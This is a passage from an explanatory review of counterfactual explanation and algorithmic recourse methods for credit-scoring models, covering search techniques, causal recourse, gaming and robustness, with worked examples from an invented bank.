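Suppose the invented bank replaced its formula with three small trees and approved anyone who got at least two votes. The first tree requires an income of at least 40, the second a debt of at most 8, and the third an income of at least 50. The applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 12, gets no votes. Feature Tweak would try each tree's requirement separately. An income of 40 gains one vote, a debt of 8 gains one, and an income of 50 gains two, so it would report the income of 50, at a distance of 2.5. But an income of 40 with a debt of 8 also gains two votes, at a distance of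 2.25. Feature Tweak misses this combination because no single tree requires both changes.

An exact search considers all the trees together. An integer programme can do this with a yes-or-no variable for each leaf. The constraints are that exactly one leaf is selected in each tree, that a single set of inputs could reach all the selected leaves, and that their votes add up to approval. MACE's formula for a random forest also considers all the trees together, and its search is exact up to its margin of accuracy. People still use shortcuts because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of trees.

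Feature Tweak returned no plausible answers in the 2019 comparison, probably because it treats every variable as a continuous number. Karimi and colleagues modified it to move its answers to permitted values. The modified version succeeded for between 68% and 100% of people in the credit and COMPAS data, but for nobody in Adult.

### Searching by queries alone

Some methods need only the model's decisions, so an adviser who has only a web form can still search for changes. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017) describes one called Growing Spheres. It generates random artificial applicants in every direction around the real one, first nearby and then further out, until the model approves one. It then undoes as many of the changes as it can without losing the approval.

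If only income and debt can change, the search would first find approvals for the loan applicant at a straight-line distance of about 2.3, near an income of £43,000 and a debt of £5,500. The second step can only simplify this answer, and undoing either change would bring back the refusal. The explanation would therefore mention both changes, although an income of £56,000 would have been enough by itself.

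The number of queries is a bigger problem. At a distance of 2.5, about one random direction in eight leads to approval, so the program soon finds one. With dozens of variables, nearly all random directions are poor, and the program may need very many queries.

Genetic search uses its queries more selectively. It starts with a set of altered records and scores each one on whether the model approves it and how little it differs from the original. It then makes new records by combining parts of the best ones and adding random changes, and repeats the process many times. The method easily handles categorical data and unusual cost functions. But it can still take thousands of queries, and two runs may find different changes, with neither known to be the smallest possible.

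### Adversarial examples

Someone trying to fool a model also looks for a small change that flips the decision. The result is an adversarial example, such as a photograph altered too faintly for a person to notice but enough to make a model misidentify what it shows. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) explains that Wachter and colleagues adapted their formula from research on these attacks.

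The search can return such inputs because training corrects a model's scores only where there are examples. Suppose the bank used a neural network and had never had an applicant with an income of about £30,000, a missed payment and a debt of £20,000. The network would still score that combination, but nothing in its training would have made the score sensible. If the score happened to be high, the search would report that the applicant could have got the loan by owing £8,000 more, because that change is only 2 units from her record, while the nearest point on the ordinary boundary is 3.25 units away.

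Under the 2017 definition, this is a good counterfactual explanation because it is true of the model, and a reviewer would find it useful. Karimi and colleagues discuss an explanation in which a few dollars in a bank account flip the decision, and they blame the model rather than the search.

A counterfactual could be harmful as advice if it falls where records are sparse. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that models tend to be least reliable there, especially near the decision boundary. A loan applicant who follows the advice may get the loan and then default on it.

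Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019) argue in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* that a counterfactual doesn't fool the model in the usual sense, because the person has to make a real effort to reach the new state. This defence is fair if the model has learned about that state, but a search that measures only distance can't ensure that it has.

### Penalties for unusual inputs

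The most direct remedy is to add a term to the formula that penalises inputs unlike those in the records. A common measure, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares how isolated a candidate is with how isolated its neighbours are. A factor near 1 is normal, but if a candidate is about 6 units from its nearest neighbours and they are about 2 units from theirs, its factor is about 3.

A penalty on unusual records pushes answers further from the person's actual record, and it works less well for some people than others. Someone with an unusual record, such as a high earner with no credit history, will usually still be unusual after a small change. The penalty therefore favours a big change that would make her typical, even if a small one would have got her the loan.

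In their 2019 tests of MACE, Karimi and colleagues also tried the simplest way to stay realistic, which is to report the closest real person who got the wanted decision. For random forests, MACE's answers were closer than that person by an average of 82% on Adult and 97% on the credit data, measured by absolute distance. On COMPAS, the figure was only 6%. COMPAS has just five variables, so most combinations probably occur somewhere in the data. These gaps overstate how much farther a change must go to be realistic, because a closer, plausible person may be missing from the records.

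### Searching in a latent space

A generative model can produce records for such missing people. The usual choice is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained on past records. The encoder compresses a record into a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds a full record from them. The possible values of these numbers form the latent space. Because the decoder learned from real records, its output tends to resemble them.

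*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) presents REVISE, a program that searches the latent space. It encodes the person's record as latent numbers, adjusts them by gradient descent, and decodes the result after each step. It stops when the decision model gives the wanted decision for the decoded record.

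Suppose the bank's autoencoder had a single latent number, and each unit added £5,000 of income, 0.6 years in the job and £500 of debt, because people who earn more also tend to borrow more. The loan applicant would need to move up 5 units, to an income of £55,000, 5 years in the job and a debt of £14,500. Those figures are believable for a borrower, but the distance is 4.75 instead of 3.25. The explanation also changes three variables, and she could easily read it as advice to borrow more.

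Joshi and colleagues' own example from 2019 shows what each approach gives up. They took a client whom a model expected to default on a credit card, and compared REVISE with Ustun, Spangher and Liu's integer programme:

| Variable | Client's record | Integer programme, linear model | REVISE, linear model | REVISE, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent payment | 80 | 6,010 | 28 | 0 |
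| Most recent bill | 2,050 | No change | 1,768 | 2,060 |
| Largest bill in six months | 2,240 | No change | 3,461 | 1,549 |
| Months of high spending | 6 | No change | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Months overdue | 12 | No change | 1.05 | 0.4 |

The integer programme's solution required a payment 75 times as large as the last one and a change in the client's marital status, which should have been excluded from the search. Joshi and colleagues consider such large single changes unrealistic. REVISE spread the change across many variables, but its answers are hardly realistic either. In its answer for the neural network, the most recent bill is larger than the largest bill in six months, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Another value, 0.05 months of high spending, is also impossible. A decoder learns what records usually look like, but its output can still break rules that every real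 record obeys, so a bank would have to enforce those rules separately.

Pawelczyk and colleagues' version, C-CHVAE, needs only the model's decisions. It makes small changes to the latent numbers, decodes the results and checks the model's decision on each. It also takes the person's immutable variables into account, so a 22-year-old without a degree gets suggestions typical of other 22-year-olds without degrees. Pawelczyk and colleagues measure how difficult a suggestion is by adding up how many percentiles each variable has to move. In an invented example, cutting credit card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raising savings from $200 to $600 takes 40 percentiles in total, while raising monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and closing three of five loans takes 75.

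In experiments on real data, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that more plausible suggestions tended to be harder to carry out. Unusual people are again at a disadvantage, because an autoencoder trained on few records like theirs has little basis for generating alternatives.

### Paths through real cases

Poyiadzi and colleagues want a realistic route as well as a realistic destination. Their example is a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double his salary. Plenty of people earn that much, but he may have no way to get there without first acquiring skills. Their program, FACE, looks for a route through the records of real people:

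1. It treats each record as a point and links those that are close together.
2. It removes links that nobody could follow, such as one to a younger age. A person can remove others, for example if he isn't willing to get divorced.
3. It makes links through sparsely populated regions longer.
4. It marks possible destinations, which are real cases that the model approves with enough confidence and that have enough similar cases around them.
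5. It finds the shortest route from the person to any of these destinations.

In the third step, Poyiadzi and colleagues weighted each link by multiplying its length by −log p, where p is the estimated density of records at its midpoint. A link of length 1 has a weight of 0.69 where the density is 0.5 and 3.0 where it is 0.05. Three links of length 1 through the well-populated region have a total weight of 2.1, so FACE selects them over a single link across the gap. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) says practical versions of FACE either use the midpoint or avoid estimating the density at all. A long link with a crowded midpoint could therefore cross an empty stretch.

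FACE never suggests a made-up applicant, but it may find no route at all. In the 2019 tests on artificial data, Poyiadzi and colleagues started with strict settings that produced no answer and relaxed them until one appeared. Relaxing them further led to bad answers. They also found a route from a handwritten zero to an eight that passed through other zeros. These tests illustrate the idea but don't show how many refused borrowers would get a usable route. People with few similar cases in the records are the most likely to get no route, and loose settings are also most dangerous for them.

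Large datasets make this worse. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), a widely used implementation of FACE needs memory proportional to the square of the number of records. A dataset of 150,000 borrowers would need a table with 22.5 billion entries. The researchers therefore used only a sample of the records, which leaves fewer links for anyone in a thinly populated region of the data.

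Reporting a real case can also expose someone else's data. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with LocalFACE, which builds the route step by step, using only the data it needs around each step. This also reveals less of the model.

A route through real records shows that people exist at every stage between a refused applicant and an approved one. But each point is a different person, recorded once, so the route doesn't show that anyone has moved from one stage to the next.

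### Generators trained once

Most of the methods above start a new search for each person. A bank that refuses thousands of people a day may prefer to train a neural network to produce explanations directly. Training is slow, but afterwards each explanation takes one quick pass through the network.

FCx (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) is an autoencoder that rebuilds a refused person's record as an approved one. Training penalises it for failing to flip the decision, for large changes, for changing many variables and for answers with a high local outlier factor (LOF). Two more penalties apply to breaking rules that people write down, such as that more education requires a higher age, and to breaking links between variables that a program has inferred from the data. A final term keeps the latent space smooth. FCx copies immutable variables from the original record.

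Markou and colleagues report that every answer from FCx produced the wanted decision, on all four datasets they used. They also checked how many answers obeyed a written rule linking two variables, and compared the results with those of an earlier generator by Mahajan, Tan and Sharma that they trained on the same rule. These are the results for three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Earlier generator: rule obeyed | FCx: rule obeyed | FCx: average number of variables changed |
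|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.4% | 82.9% | 4.6 |
| Law School | 75.5% | 94.6% | 7.0 |
| Folktables (income) | 68.0% | 84.3% | 5.0 |

On the fourth dataset, a set of census records, 90.8% of FCx's answers satisfied the rule, a clear improvement on the earlier generator. Most of the other methods in the comparison did much worse, but they were not trained on the rule, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would do with that training.

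These figures show that FCx does not guarantee feasibility, although Markou and colleagues write in their abstract that it does. About one answer in six on Adult broke a rule that the network had been trained to follow, for instance by increasing education without increasing age. An integer programme or MACE could impose the same rule as a strict constraint and never break it. FCx also changes many variables, about half of them on Adult and Folktables.

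The plausibility scores also need careful interpretation, because the LOF, as Markou and colleagues define it, compares each generated answer with other generated answers. A generator that gave everyone similar answers could therefore score well even if those answers were far from any real applicant.

Training took roughly 36 minutes on the Adult data (50 passes of about 43 seconds each) and 2.7 hours on Folktables (25 passes of about 386 seconds each). These times would be manageable for a bank. It could check each answer for broken rules before sending it, then use a slower search for the people whose answers failed.

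## From changed inputs to actions with consequences

Almost every search method described so far returns a set of altered inputs and leaves the applicant to bring them about. But changing one input can change others. If she finds better-paid work, she may use part of the extra money to pay off debt, or she may take out a car loan because she can now afford the payments. Either way, her next application will differ from the one the program found, and the bank may not make the decision the program predicted.

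### Acting on one variable

Suppose that for each extra £1,000 of income, the applicant cuts her debt by £300. The extra £1,000 then adds 0.05 to her score directly and 0.03 through the lower debt, or 0.08 in all. She needs 1.3 points, so raising her income by £16,250, to £46,250, is enough. The income given in the counterfactual explanation was £56,000, nearly £10,000 more than she needs.

Earning more could also lead her to borrow more, as it did in the earlier example of Pearl's method, where an income of £56,000 was no longer enough. If she borrows an extra £300 for each extra £1,000 she earns, that £1,000 adds only 0.02 to her score, and she has to earn £95,000 to get the loan. If she borrowed more than £500 for each extra £1,000, earning more would lower her score.

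In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who want a bigger crop from a rice paddy. A counterfactual explanation might recommend higher ground. But if the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the colder paddy may yield no more than the old one. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making the changes an explanation lists produces the record it describes only if the changed variables don't affect any others. The applicant could still produce the record in her explanation by earning £56,000 and keeping her debt at exactly £12,000. But keeping it there may take effort, which a distance formula ignores because it counts only the variables that change.

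### The cheapest intervention

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for actions instead of records:

min over A: cost(A; x), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

A is a set of interventions, each of which fixes one variable at a chosen value, and h is the bank's decision. F is the set of equations in a structural causal model that calculates a person's recorded variables from her background factors. F⁻¹ recovers those factors from her record, and F_A is F with some equations replaced by the interventions in A. Further constraints keep the actions possible and the resulting record plausible.

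For each candidate action, the program calculates x′ in Pearl's three steps. In the loan case, the equation for debt is debt = u − 0.3 × income:

1. **Abduction.** The applicant's background factor, u, is 21, since 12 = u − 9.
2. **Action.** The program sets income to 46.25 and leaves the equation for debt alone.
3. **Prediction.** Her debt falls to 21 − 13.875 = 7.125, and her score is 0.

With the scales used earlier (8 for income and 4 for debt), this action measures 16.25/8, or about 2.03 units. But the new record is 3.25 units from the old one, because her debt has changed too. A record with an income of £56,000 and unchanged debt is the same distance away. A search that minimises distance would rate the two records equally, although the first requires £9,750 less in pay.

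The modeller must also decide what kind of intervention each action is. Suppose the applicant earns £10,000 more and pays off £5,000 of debt. If she pays this on top of the £3,000 that her higher income would have removed anyway, she owes £4,000 and the bank approves her. If the £5,000 includes that £3,000, she owes £7,000, scores −0.3 and the bank refuses her again. Karimi and colleagues call the payment on top an additive intervention. A structural intervention would fix her debt at £7,000 regardless of her income.

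They tested their search on 50 people whom a model had classed as risky in the German credit data. One, a 32-year-old man, wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. Under the older formulation, the advice was to wait six years. Under the causal search, it was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across all 50 people, the older advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

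Karimi and colleagues had already proved that the causal search can't require more effort when both searches may use the same actions, so the direction of that result was certain. They had also fitted linear causal equations to the data and treated them as true when judging whether an action worked. The experiment therefore gives an idea of how much effort a correct causal model could save, but it doesn't test whether this one was correct.

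### When nobody knows the equations

Karimi and colleagues concede that people rarely know the true causal model. The £300 in the loan example is invented, and a real bank would have to estimate it. Small errors matter because the smallest action that would get the loan approved takes the applicant exactly to the decision boundary. If she actually cuts her debt by only £250 for each extra £1,000 of income, an income of £46,250 gives her a score of −0.08, and the bank refuses her. If her debt doesn't respond to her income at all, the same income gives her a score of −0.49.

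More data won't necessarily solve this. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that when an action affects other variables, nobody can in general guarantee its result without the true equations, however much data they have and of whatever kind. A version of their argument applies to the loan. Suppose that at incomes of both £30,000 and £40,000, half of people owe £4,000 and half owe £12,000. A pay rise might change nobody's debt, or it might make heavy borrowers careful and careful people reckless, so that the two halves swap places. The records would look the same either way. So would the results of an experiment that assigned incomes at random, because the experimenter never sees one person at both incomes at once. But if the applicant earned £40,000, she would score −0.8 if debts stayed the same and 0 if they swapped.

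Karimi and colleagues respond by aiming for a high probability of success instead of a guarantee. One of their methods uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over all the curves that might link a variable to its causes. The program averages over these curves to get a range of consequences for each action. It accepts an action only if the average predicted probability of approval is at least 0.5 plus a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose the bank estimates that the applicant will cut her debt by £300 per extra £1,000, with a standard deviation of £50. With a margin of two standard deviations, the bank would plan for a cut of only £200 and advise an income of about £48,600 instead of £46,250.

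The Gaussian process method assumes that background factors simply add to the effect of the known causes and follow a bell curve. The other method doesn't need this assumption. It takes people who match the applicant on every variable that the action can't affect, and estimates how the action would turn out for them on average. To assess a pay rise, it might match people on years in the job and missed payments, but it would ignore the applicant's debt, because the rise could change it.

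They compared these methods on simulated loan applicants with seven variables, including education, income and savings. Because they had written the true equations themselves, they could check whether each piece of advice would have worked. The costs are percentages of each variable's range:

| How the program predicts consequences | Linear model: advice that works | Cost | Neural network: advice that works | Cost |
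|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 11.0 |
| Best-fitting straight lines | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 11.0 |
| Best-fitting curves | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 11.1 |
| Gaussian process with margin | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 11.7 |
| Similar people with margin | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 12.0 |

For the linear model, the straight-line estimates produced advice that took almost the same effort as the right advice but failed four times out of five. The Gaussian process avoided this, but its advice took about 14% more effort. The programs that relied on a single estimate had no margin, so part of the improvement probably comes from the margin alone. A bank without the expertise for Gaussian processes might get some of the benefit by advising people to go a little further than its estimate requires.

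### When nobody knows the graph

All the programs in that comparison had the correct causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. But the data often fit several graphs equally well. Income and debt may move in opposite directions because people who earn more pay off their debts, or because people with few debts can afford to train for better jobs. If the second explanation is right, a pay rise won't reduce the applicant's debt, and £46,250 is not enough.

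*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) looks for actions that succeed whichever causal graph is true. In its example, the data can't show whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce his debt or his debt prevents him from saving. The easiest action under either graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder one that sets both savings and debt works under both. The refused loan applicant has a similar option. If she deliberately brings her income to £40,000 and her debt to £4,000, the bank will approve her whichever way the arrow points. The effort required rises from 2.03 to 3.25.

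One approach starts from a Markov equivalence class, the set of causal graphs that imply the same statistical independences and so can't be told apart by them. It fits Gaussian processes for each graph and applies a safety margin. The strict version returns the least demanding action that passes under every graph, while the relaxed version accepts an action that passes under a required share of the graphs, such as 80%.

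With 20 variables in a chain, the class contained 20 graphs. The strict program found advice for 341 of 1,000 simulated people, and the advice worked for 251 of them. The relaxed program found advice for 436 people, but it worked for only 184. The relaxed program could accept an action that failed under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four. When Li and colleagues rechecked the relaxed advice against new samples from the fitted models, all 436 actions passed, so a bank relying on this check would not have known that more than half of its advice was wrong.

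The results were different for simulated loan applicants. Here the relaxed program required success under half of the graphs:

| Could people change their savings directly? | Candidate graphs | People given strict advice, of 1,000 | People given relaxed advice, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | 937 | 937 |
| Yes | 8 | 922 | 933 |
| No | 4 | 200 | 225 |
| No | 8 | 19 | 202 |

When people could change their savings, uncertainty about the graph hardly mattered, and nearly all the strict program's advice worked. If savings were fixed, the strict program produced little advice, and with eight graphs the relaxed program helped more people, both in prediction and in practice.

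Li and colleagues supplied the class of graphs themselves. A bank would have to estimate it from data, and a mistake could exclude the true graph. They also assumed that no unrecorded factor affects two variables at once, which seems optimistic for income and debt, since health, for example, could easily affect both.

### Checking a record without a causal model

For these reasons, it is tempting to leave out the causal model. As Wachter and colleagues argue, that is the right choice when a person only wants to check her data for mistakes.

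A causal calculation could mislead her. Suppose each extra £1,000 of income reduces her debt by £300, and the bank tells her that she needed an income of £46,250. She finds that she already earns £47,000 and that a clerk typed 30 instead of 47. Correcting the entry leaves her debt at £12,000 and raises her score only to −0.45, so the bank refuses her again. For checking the entry, the right figure was £56,000, which assumes that her debt stays the same.

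Karimi and colleagues accept this use of counterfactual explanations and object only to treating them as advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model could help experts such as doctors choose a treatment. The two positions are compatible. A bank could give the applicant both figures, as long as it explained that £56,000 is for checking her recorded income and £46,250 is an estimate of what she would need to earn.

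### Acceptance without improvement

Causal recourse, as Karimi and colleagues formulate it, models how a person's inputs affect one another but not how they affect whether she repays the loan. Suppose the applicant borrows £12,000 from her brother and pays off all the debt on her record. Her score rises to −0.1, and a £2,000 pay rise takes it to 0. The bank approves her, although she owes as much as before. Borrowing from family to raise a bank balance, an action Karimi and colleagues mention in *Algorithmic Recourse*, has the same flaw.

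*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the actual outcome being predicted. In its example, a hospital admits visitors only if a model predicts that they are unlikely to have Covid. Cough drops may hide a visitor's symptoms and get him in, but he is just as infectious, whereas getting vaccinated lowers the real risk. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "gaming" for acceptance without improvement, such as when a person opens dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

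To prevent this, König and colleagues add the real outcome, Y, to the causal model. For an action a and a person with record x, they define the improvement confidence:

γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x)

For a loan, Y = 1 means that the person repays. The program looks for the action that takes the least effort and whose γ reaches a chosen target, such as 0.95. Symptoms are an effect of infection, so changing them with cough drops can't raise γ, and the program never recommends it. The program can calculate γ for the individual if the full causal model is known, but only an average for similar people if just the causal graph is known.

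The person also wants to be accepted, and König and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance of that. Suppose the model outputs a probability of repayment, that this averages γ among people who have taken the action, and that the bank approves anyone above a threshold t. Let η be the share it approves. An approved person's probability is at most 1 and a refused person's is at most t, so γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives:

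η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, at least 90% of people who follow the advice get approved. With γ at 0.75, the guarantee falls to 50%, and with γ at 0.5 it disappears.

The guarantee depends on the model's output averaging γ. In the version based on similar people, an accurate ordinary model meets this condition if there are no hidden common causes and people's new records resemble ones it was trained on. In the individual version, the bank needs an additional model that uses the person's old record and her actions as well as her new record. Two applicants with identical current records could then get different decisions, which the bank might find hard to justify to the one it refused.

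König and colleagues tested their method on four fully or partly simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In three of the datasets, people could game the model with little effort. Ordinary counterfactual explanations and causal recourse improved almost nobody in these three, while the new method reliably led to improvement. In one of them, a model predicted job applicants' programming skill partly from their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The older methods recommended only polishing the GitHub profile, for instance by adding more entries. The new method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience.

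In the fourth dataset, every input was a cause of the outcome, so gaming was impossible. Causal recourse still improved the outcome for only about half of the people, because it stopped as soon as the predicted probability reached 50%. All these figures depend on correct causal knowledge, which was available because König and colleagues had written the equations.

### Who pays for improvement

The same experiment shows why applicants might object. Those who followed the gaming advice spent less effort than those who followed the improving advice, and the original model accepted them at least as often. Someone who wants one particular job is better off adding to her GitHub profile than spending years on a degree.

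König and colleagues argue that she should want improvement anyway. If a lender promises to honour advice that doesn't improve anything, it commits to wrong decisions. If it makes no promise, she may do the work and then find that the lender has retrained its model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) sets out to define this problem. König and colleagues also oppose restricting the search to actions that the current model would accept. If the causal model predicts that an easier action would improve someone's prospects but the decision model wouldn't detect the improvement, they would change how the lender decides rather than withhold the option.

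This is a good argument against giving people advice that will soon stop working, but a weaker one for making the applicant bear the whole burden. The employer chose a model that rewards GitHub activity and will hire an unskilled person who happens to have a busy profile, without requiring a degree. König and colleagues concede that gaming can be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose.

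The lender could instead rely less on variables that people can game, but König and colleagues point out that this may make its predictions less accurate, because such variables can be useful predictors, as symptoms are of infection. Avasarala and colleagues propose choosing the model and the advice together, accounting for how people will respond, but their method still needs the causal graph.

A lender that can make conditional offers may also make them to people it would otherwise have approved outright. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) analyses this with an economic model of a decision-maker who can accept, reject or make a conditional offer. Applicants just below the old cutoff gain a chance of acceptance, but those just above it now have to complete the recourse first. At the invented bank, someone who scores 0.1 and would have got the loan might instead have to pay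 off £3,000 first. More effective recourse doesn't necessarily help applicants, because it can lead the lender to make its existing conditions stricter. Competition protects applicants somewhat, because they can compare the offer with another lender's terms.

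## Whether the advice still holds later

Suppose the refused applicant raises her income to £56,000, the figure in her explanation, and nothing else on her record changes. The bank has meanwhile retrained its model on newer loans, which left the four weights unchanged but lowered the constant from −1 to −1.2. She now scores −0.2, and the bank refuses her again. An income of £60,000 would have been enough under both models, at a distance of 3.75 instead of 3.25.

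Advice can also fail for reasons other than retraining. The applicant might fall slightly short of the target. The bank might switch to another model that is just as accurate overall but treats her differently. Or so many people might follow the same advice that the bank changes its requirements. Researchers call an explanation robust if it stays valid despite such differences, and each kind of failure needs its own remedy.

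### Retraining on new data

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) examines models that a lender retrains because time has passed, the data come from another place, or someone has corrected errors in the records. It finds that any of these can invalidate the advice of leading methods. It also proves a trade-off between the effort advice requires and its chance of failing, as in the loan example, where the smallest change leaves no room for the decision boundary to move.

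Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, measured how often this happens. They trained a model on one version of a dataset, generated advice for people it refused, trained a second model on another version, and checked whether the second model would accept people who had followed the advice. They compared Wachter and colleagues' gradient search and the integer programme of Ustun, Spangher and Liu with their own method, ROAR. For logistic regression, these are the shares of advice that worked under the second model, with the average effort in brackets:

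| What changed between the models | Gradient search | Integer programme | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit data, after corrections | 54% (1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
| American small-business loans, over time | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
| Portuguese students, at another school | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |

Nearly all the advice had worked under the first model. The German result is the most worrying for lenders, because correcting coding errors invalidated almost half of the older methods' advice even though nothing about the borrowers had changed. The student test is harsher than ordinary retraining, since a lender would rarely replace its model with one trained on a different population.

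ROAR looks for advice that would survive the worst change to the model within a chosen range:

min over x′, max over δ: ℓ(f(x′; w + δ), 1) + λ d(x, x′)

Here w stands for the model's weights, δ is a change to them, and ℓ is a penalty for falling short of approval. In this formula, λ multiplies the distance, so a larger λ favours advice that is easier to follow. The program finds the change to the weights that would most damage its current advice, adjusts the advice to counter that change, and repeats until the advice stops changing.

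For a linear model, the worst change is easy to find. If each weight can move by up to ε, the most damaging model lowers the weight of every positive input by ε and raises the weight of every negative one. So:

worst-case score = original score − ε × Σ |x′ₖ|

If the constant can move too, the sum includes a 1 for it. Dividing the loan model's inputs by their scales turns an income of £56,000 into 7, a debt of £12,000 into 3, 2 years in the job into 0.67 and a missed payment into 1. With the constant, these add up to 12.67. If ε is 0.02, the applicant's score could therefore drop from 0 to about −0.25.

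### What the margin costs

A larger ε protects her against larger changes, but the effort rises faster than the protection. If she can change only her income, these are the figures:

| Possible change in each weight (ε) | Income needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £56,000 | 3.25 |
| 0.02 | £61,300 | 3.92 |
| 0.05 | £70,500 | 5.06 |
| 0.1 | £89,800 | 7.47 |
| 0.2 | £157,300 | 15.92 |

The income weight is 0.4 on this scale, so an ε of 0.1 allows it to change by up to a quarter of its value. With an ε of 0.4, the weight could fall to zero, and then no salary would be enough.

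If she can also pay off debt, the easiest safe option with ε at 0.02 becomes clearing the debt and raising her income to £34,800, at a distance of 3.60. Once she owes nothing, it doesn't matter how heavily the next model weighs debt. But this is true only if zero on the bank's scale means no debt. Upadhyay and colleagues rescale each input so that 0 means average, and on that scale the safest debt would be an average one. A programmer who rescales the data could therefore change the advice without meaning to.

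ROAR roughly tripled the effort required in Upadhyay and colleagues' German results, which contradicts their claim that it doesn't substantially increase effort. On the small-business loans, ROAR required slightly less effort than gradient search, but twice as much as the integer programme. They also tested Karimi and colleagues' causal method on the German data. 93% of its advice survived retraining, at an average effort of 4.73, although the method isn't designed to produce advice that lasts. Advice that takes people well past the boundary may last longer, whether or not the method was designed for that.

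ROAR is weaker on neural networks because it approximates them linearly. On the German data, 22% of its advice for a neural network failed even before anyone retrained the model.

Some of the extra effort ROAR requires comes from its search rather than from robustness itself. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) compared ROAR with an exact algorithm for linear models, using a score that combines the penalty for missing approval under the worst model with the effort multiplied by λ. Lower scores are better. In one test on small-business loans, where each weight could move by up to 0.5, the exact algorithm averaged 0.53 and ROAR averaged 2.10. On the German data, the scores were 1.12 and 1.54.

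Kyaw and colleagues also offer an algorithm that limits the overall change in the weights instead of each change separately. It assumes that the worst model differs from the original in just one weight. This is true when the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, as in their main comparison, but not for other measures they claim to cover, such as straight-line distance. With inputs of 3 and 4 and a limit of 1 on that distance, changing one weight lowers the score by at most 4, but changing both can lower it by 5. Advice that holds under the algorithm's worst model could then fail.

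### When the person misses the target

The applicant might aim for a salary of £56,000 and be offered £55,000, or her bonus might be smaller than she expected. If the advice gave an exact target, a small shortfall could lead the bank to refuse her again, even if it hasn't changed its model.

*Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) presents PROBE, a method that lets the user choose an invalidation probability, the chance that small random errors in carrying out the advice will lead to another refusal. Suppose the loan applicant's eventual income is normally distributed around her target, with a standard deviation of £2,000. If she aims for exactly £56,000, she has a 50% chance of falling short. She would need to aim for about £58,600 to cut this to 10%, or about £60,700 to cut it to 1%. The distance rises from 3.25 to 3.57 for the 10% risk and 3.83 for the 1% risk. She could choose this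 probability herself, whereas few applicants could relate ROAR's ε to their lives. A 30% risk might be acceptable to someone who can easily reapply, but not to someone giving up a job to retrain.

Advice that allows for likely errors usually requires much smaller changes than advice that allows for the worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* reports that ROAR and ARAR, a related method that guards against the worst error in the inputs, required changes up to ten times as large as PROBE's. They came close to eliminating failures only for linear models. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that ROAR's advice could be 30 times as far from the person's record as that of its own method. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS bail data, ROAR's advice was on average farther from the person's record than the two most different people in the dataset were from each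 other. Both comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, and ROAR was built for changes in the model, not for human error. Even so, the COMPAS result shows that advice with a worst-case guarantee can be impossible to follow, and therefore useless to the person it is meant to protect.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

A lender may have several models that predict defaults equally well but decide some individual cases differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the invented bank has a second model:

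score = 0.04 × income + 0.1 × years in job − 0.15 × debt − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.2

The second model also refuses the applicant, with a score of −1.4. If she raises her income to £56,000, the original model approves her but the second still refuses her, with a score of −0.36. If she instead reaches an income of £40,000 and a debt of £4,000, both models approve her. Under the original model, the two options are equally distant from her record, so in this case the more robust advice doesn't require a larger change.

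Retraining can change the bank's model even without new data. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) describes earlier research in which advice failed after researchers retrained a model from different random starting weights or with one record left out of the data.

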